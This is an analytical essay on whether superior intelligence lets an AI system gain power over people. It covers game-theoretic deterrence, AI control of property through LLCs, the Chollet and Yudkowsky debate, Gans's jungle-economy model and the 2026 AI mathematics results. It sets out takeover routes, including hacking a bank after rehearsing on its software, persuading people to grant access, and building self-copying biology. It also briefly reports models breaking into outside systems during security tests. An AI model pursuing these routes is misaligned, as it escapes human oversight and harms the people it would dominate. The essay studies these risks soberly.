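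Contracts could change this by giving both sides the prospect of repeated trade. Suppose each round has a probability q of being followed by another, and an attack ends all trust. An attacker gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, while each side gets 3 per round if both stay peaceful. Both then do better with peace if q is greater than 1/3. An AI system that owned property could also lose it in court if it broke the law.

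This works only if the AI system can't permanently defeat humanity. If it could, it would get 4 in every round with nobody left to punish it, and peace would never give it more. Trade might still keep the peace if people made something the system valued more than what it could seize, but that becomes less likely as AI learns to do everything people do. The proposal therefore protects people best against moderately powerful AI systems.

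Property rights would also remove the barrier that, according to Grace, stops AI systems from building up wealth. An AI system has few living costs and could reinvest nearly everything it earned. If it began with 0.1% of the world's wealth, and its holdings grew by 10% a year while total wealth grew by 3%, it would own half of everything after about 95 years. If its holdings grew by 30% a year, it would take about 27 years. Governments could tax or cap such fortunes, provided they acted before the AI systems were rich enough to influence them.

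Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Such laws may not prevent AI from controlling property, because companies are legal persons. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that an American limited liability company could adopt an operating agreement that puts software in charge of the company. If he is right, an AI system could control a company's money and sign contracts in its name even if no legislature had granted the AI any rights.

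## Could much greater intelligence make up for what an AI system lacks?

An AI system that ran a limited liability company would have money because a person had founded the company and put the system in charge. A much more intelligent system might not need that help. It might earn money online, talk people into working for it, and eventually design machines to replace them. If so, knowledge, means of acting and legal standing would not be separate requirements for power, because a sufficiently intelligent system could obtain them all.

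Chollet argued against this kind of thinking in a 2017 essay, and Yudkowsky defended it in a reply that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. They were debating an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI system designs a better one, but most of their arguments apply equally to gaining power.

### Is a mind tied to its situation?

Chollet sees a mind as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing, tools and a society. He argues that improving the mind alone soon stops helping, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt doesn't make a factory produce much more. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across every possible problem. He concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that human intelligence is specialized for being human, as an octopus's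 is for being an octopus.

Yudkowsky replies that the theorem averages over countless worlds that have no patterns, while ours has plenty. His example is a rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads next time at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 67%. This works for a coin with any bias, which makes it more general than a rule that always gives 73%. People are more general still, because they would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails. A mind can therefore be general enough for our world without being good at every conceivable problem. Yudkowsky points out that people can walk on the Moon, although evolution did not prepare them for it.

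He is right about the theorem. The dispute about bodies is harder to settle. Chollet asks whether a newborn human brain could even learn to move an octopus's body, and notes that children who grow up without human company never develop normal language. Yudkowsky answers that a mind may need some experience, but not much. If an AI system took three days to learn to control eight arms, the delay would hardly matter. He argues that human brains evolved where other people were always around, so there was no selection for brains that develop without them, but an engineer might manage to build one.

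The three-day figure is a guess, and robotics suggests that it is optimistic. Nine years later, companies were still paying people to film their housework so that robots could learn it. The isolated children are weaker evidence about AI, because training a model on human writing gives it something like an upbringing.

Chollet also argues that self-improvement is common but never leads to explosive growth. Empires use conquered land to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits, but accumulating obstacles slow their growth. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the 50 years before. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around shortages. Both could be right, because the number of scientists rose steeply over the twentieth century, so science as a whole may have kept up its pace while each scientist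 discovered less.

### What AlphaGo Zero learned without people

Chollet's main claim is that intelligence resides mostly in civilisation. Billions of people, with their books and computers, brought AI to its current level, so he doesn't expect any single AI system to advance it further alone.

Yudkowsky offers AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. Go players built up their knowledge over more than 2,000 years and handed it down through teachers and records of great matches. The first AlphaGo learned from such records, but AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules. Its neural network estimated which moves were promising in a position and who would win. A search program used those estimates to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network had. Training then brought the network's estimates closer to the search's choices and the game's final result. After three days and 4.9 million games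 against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

So a single system can overtake a whole human tradition, and Chollet's claim can't be true of every field. But AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second, which was possible because the rules of Go are short and exact enough for a computer to simulate the game completely. If each game had been an experiment lasting a day, running 4.9 million of them one after another would have taken more than 13,000 years. A thousand laboratories working at once would still have needed 13 years. Some tasks, such as staging a coup, can't be practiced repeatedly under the same conditions at all.

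Some routes to power do resemble Go. An AI system that wanted to break into a bank's computers could run its own copy of the bank's software and attack the copy thousands of times before attacking the bank. It couldn't practise on the bank's managers in the same way.

Even at Go, a program with superhuman skill had weaknesses that a person could exploit. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading program that had also learned by playing itself. He used an odd strategy that another program had found by searching for weaknesses in his opponent.

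### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game against thousands of people on the internet. Four younger masters suggested moves, and the players argued about them in an online forum and voted on each move. Kasparov won after four months.

Yudkowsky infers that human minds combine very inefficiently, because they can exchange ideas only through speech and writing, which are slow. One person beat thousands, so an AI system might beat a thousand people without having a thousand times one person's processing power.

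The inference is reasonable for tasks like chess, where somebody has to choose one good move and a crowd of weaker players adds little to its best member. Most of the work that makes a society powerful is easier to divide up. A thousand ordinary farmers, for example, will grow far more wheat than one brilliant farmer. Kasparov also had a civilisation's knowledge to draw on, since he had trained from childhood in the Soviet Union, which had the strongest chess tradition in the world. His opponents had inherited much the same knowledge, so the game compares two ways of using it.

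### One mind compared with a society

Grace argues in the AI Impacts essay that people who imagine a slightly superhuman machine often compare it with the wrong thing. Societies invent weapons, but these people picture the machine quickly inventing weapons better than any that exist. Someone who expects a system a little smarter than one person to outdo the Manhattan Project's workforce is, Grace says, "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand". A person twice as clever as everybody else gets a somewhat larger share of the technology everyone already has, rather than technology that is twice as good.

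Yudkowsky imagines a very different machine, with a brain 100 times the size of von Neumann's that runs a million times faster. If the Manhattan Project took 300,000 person-years, a mind that thought a million times faster than a person could do that much thinking in under four months. But most of the project's workers were building and running the plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and thinking faster would not have done that physical work.

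Grace accepts that the total amount of thinking matters. AI systems that together are only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably can't take over the world, but systems that together match a million present-day civilisations probably can. Companies can run so many copies of a model that an AI workforce could become more capable than one genius long before any single copy was vastly cleverer than people.

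She also warns against comparing AI agents with unaided people. A person with a good AI tool may do nearly as well as an independent agent on large, slow tasks such as scientific research, where consulting the tool takes little time. Agents should have a bigger advantage in situations that change faster than a person can follow.

### How much room is there above human performance?

A task's headroom is how far the best possible performance exceeds the best human performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful adult already plays perfectly. Other tasks have little. Grace guesses that forks are 95% as good as they could be, in which case even a superb designer couldn't make one twice as useful.

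Greater intelligence can also have little room to improve results on difficult tasks. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in today's measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every two days, halving them at the start gains only two more days of useful forecasts, and measuring 1,000 times as accurately gains about 20. A more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements would still face this limit. If politics is partly chaotic, long and intricate plots will tend to fail however clever the plotter is. A plotter can still prepare for many outcomes and react quickly, as a ship's captain prepares for storms without being able to predict them a month ahead.

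Grace expects a lot of headroom above human performance where people use clumsy methods, as they do in mental arithmetic, and where only thinking time limits speed. Contests also have headroom in one sense, because being slightly better than the opponent always helps, but the advantage disappears if both sides improve. She imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, and verdicts staying much the same. An AI system would gain power from contests mainly while its opponents had nothing comparable.

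Yudkowsky asks why a superhuman AI couldn't "eat the stock market". The Medallion Fund, which mathematicians and physicists run with computers, earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Its managers keep it to roughly $10 billion because their methods don't work with much larger sums. That suggests a limit on how much of the market anyone could win by trading. But $10 billion would pay for many helpers, so an AI system might need only a small part of the money available in the market.

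### The mathematics of 2026

Until recently, nobody knew how much better mathematics could get than the best human work. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes how quickly that changed. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly famous problem for the first time. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

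In October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more problems at once. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow estimated that his field had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades. He also noted that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. Forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, dozens of people had run the code and several independent programs had confirmed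 the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Claude did this with human help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months, starting from a simpler version of the problem, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof also draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to a number theorist cited in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

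### A refutation with no practical use

AI needed less help to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c above zero, so even the best method would slow down by a constant factor with each added variable. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard.

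In October 2026 OpenAI's AI found a method for solving 3-SAT whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new exponent as roughly n × log log n/√(log n), so the exponential time hypothesis is false. Anthropic's model had found its own method ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model found the core of this method with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens, or about ten million words. The paper cites 92 earlier works.

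These results count against Chollet, because a single model did what a whole research community hadn't managed in 27 years. They also support part of his view, since the models had learned from that community's work. Two companies reached the same result at almost the same time, so a system far ahead of people may still not be far ahead of its rivals.

The refutation has no practical value so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the better of the two versions of OpenAI's method beats trying every possibility only for puzzles with at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store such a puzzle. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of OpenAI's method will ever beat the method programs already use.

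The most famous remaining question, P versus NP, asks whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. Fortnow also thinks AI won't settle this one soon (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). But he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding its own proofs within five years, so his scepticism deserves only moderate weight.

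### Did solving these problems bring any control?

None of these discoveries put an AI system in control of anything. The companies and their mathematicians decided what to publish and when, and anyone can now use the results.

Williams recalls that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagined an AI system that turned the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis. The real system used computers that people had given it. That shows only that it could do the job without seizing resources. Nobody knows what a system would do if it needed more than people would give it.

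Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, and compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The danger in his comparison is what somebody could do next with the same ability. Williams says this ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

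Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI because checking a proof takes no experiments. The 2026 results are strong evidence that reasoning has a lot of room to improve, but they provide little evidence about how much reasoning alone can achieve in fields where the answers have to come from experiments.

### What if experiments take time?

Yudkowsky imagines speeding up AI researchers' brains 1,000-fold but leaving them with ordinary computers. He expects AI progress to become perhaps only 50 times faster, because the researchers would have to wait for their programs to run. The same reasoning applies to any work that mixes thinking with waiting. If thinking takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. A clever researcher can also choose better experiments and so need fewer. The table shows both effects, with thinking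 1,000 times faster.

| Share of the time spent thinking | Speed-up with the same experiments | Speed-up with a tenth as many experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91 times | 503 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 20 times |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 11 times |

When experiments take up most of the time, thinking faster achieves almost nothing, but choosing better experiments still helps a great deal. How much intelligence can speed up a field such as medicine therefore depends mainly on how many experiments it can make unnecessary. Grace doubts that AI would make medicine "lightning fast", and some of its delays are hard to avoid. If a drug's long-term effects take five years to appear, no choice of experiment will show them in a week, though a good enough simulation of the body might predict some of them.

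Yudkowsky suggests that an AI system able to design any protein could escape dependence on the human economy by building its own biology, and then machines that copy themselves. Designing proteins to order no longer sounds far-fetched, although about nine in ten of GPT-6.2's new binders (proteins meant to stick to a target) failed in the laboratory. But designing a protein that sticks to its target is still very far from building a self-copying factory. The system would also have to get somebody to make the first proteins, which again requires money, persuasion or deception.

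### Gaining power in a jungle economy

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) builds an economic model of this problem of the first step. Gans borrows the idea of a lawless "jungle economy", where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. In the model, an AI wants resources for some purpose such as making paperclips. It starts with no resources and no more strength than the weakest person, but it can use resources to become stronger.

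Gans finds that the AI will end up with everything if each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses. However, the resources for each increase have to come from what the AI has already taken. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| Group of people, weakest first | Resources it holds | Total spending on strength needed to beat it | Total the AI has taken so far |
|---|---|---|---|
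| First | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Third | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Fourth | 100 | 45 | 30 |

The AI beats the first three groups but can't beat the fourth. Doing so would gain it far more than it used, but it needs 45 and has taken only 30. If it were clever enough to build the same strength with half as much, it would need only 22.5 and could take everything.

Halving the resources needed to beat a group would not help the AI beat the first one if that took any resources, because the AI starts with none. Gans's model therefore requires that the first step take no resources. He notes that philosophers usually account for this step by supposing that the AI persuades people or trades with them.

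The model leaves out alliances, such as weak people uniting against a thief or Cortés using local allies against the Aztecs. It also leaves out owners, who might give an AI system a large budget on its first day.

Gans then argues that an AI might choose not to gain power. He assumes that it could improve itself only by building separate, specialised AIs, and that doing so at full speed would require one that specialised in gaining power. That specialist would be stronger than the paperclip-maker and would try to take everything for itself. The paperclip-maker would have the same problem controlling the specialist that people have controlling AI, so it would never switch the specialist on.

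Gans's argument fails, as he acknowledges, if an AI can improve itself without changing its goals. An AI may also not need to build specialists to improve, since general-purpose models already prove theorems and break into computers without a specialist for each task. People could also deliberately build an AI that specialises in gaining power. The argument does give a cautious system a reason to hesitate before creating a successor, but that is much weaker protection than a guarantee that the system will never gain power.

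### If the factors multiply, or if intelligence can buy them

Two simple models with invented numbers show what is at stake in the disagreement. In both, power is intelligence × means of acting × standing, where standing covers money, rights and trust. In the multiplying model, a system has only the means and standing that others give it. In the buying model, it can use its intelligence to get more, adding a tenth of its intelligence score to each of the other two factors every year.

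| | Intelligence | Means | Standing | Power in the multiplying model | Power after a year in the buying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company director | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 54 |
| Isolated AI | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| AI with slight access | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 12,100 |

If the factors only multiply, the isolated AI has no power, however intelligent it becomes, as long as its means or standing is exactly zero. One unit of each would make it twice as powerful as the director, and people already give AI systems network connections and budgets. If the AI can use its intelligence to acquire means and standing, keeping it isolated at the start makes little difference by the end of the year.

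The real world probably lies between the models, at a point that varies by factor. It seems easier to use intelligence to get money than to get time in a laboratory. People's trust may depend more on a system's record than on its arguments.

The multiplying model would gain support if AI systems became much cleverer without gaining any influence where people refused them access, or if new drugs still took as long to develop after AI had surpassed the best chemists. The model fits the 19 days in June 2026 when Anthropic's two best AI systems had hardly any customers, though those systems may not have tried to do anything about it. It also fits the studies of chief executives and politicians, but differences in intelligence between people may be too small to show what a vastly cleverer mind could achieve.

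The buying model would gain support if AI systems acquired money, accounts or helpers that nobody had given them, and if more capable systems acquired more. It would also gain support if each new generation of models needed fewer experiments to make a discovery, or could persuade people to grant it access they had meant to refuse.

There is already some evidence that an AI system can use skill to gain means of acting that it lacked. Anthropic's models did this when they broke into outside systems during security tests. But they started with computers, electricity and a working internet connection, and no AI system has yet had to start with nothing.
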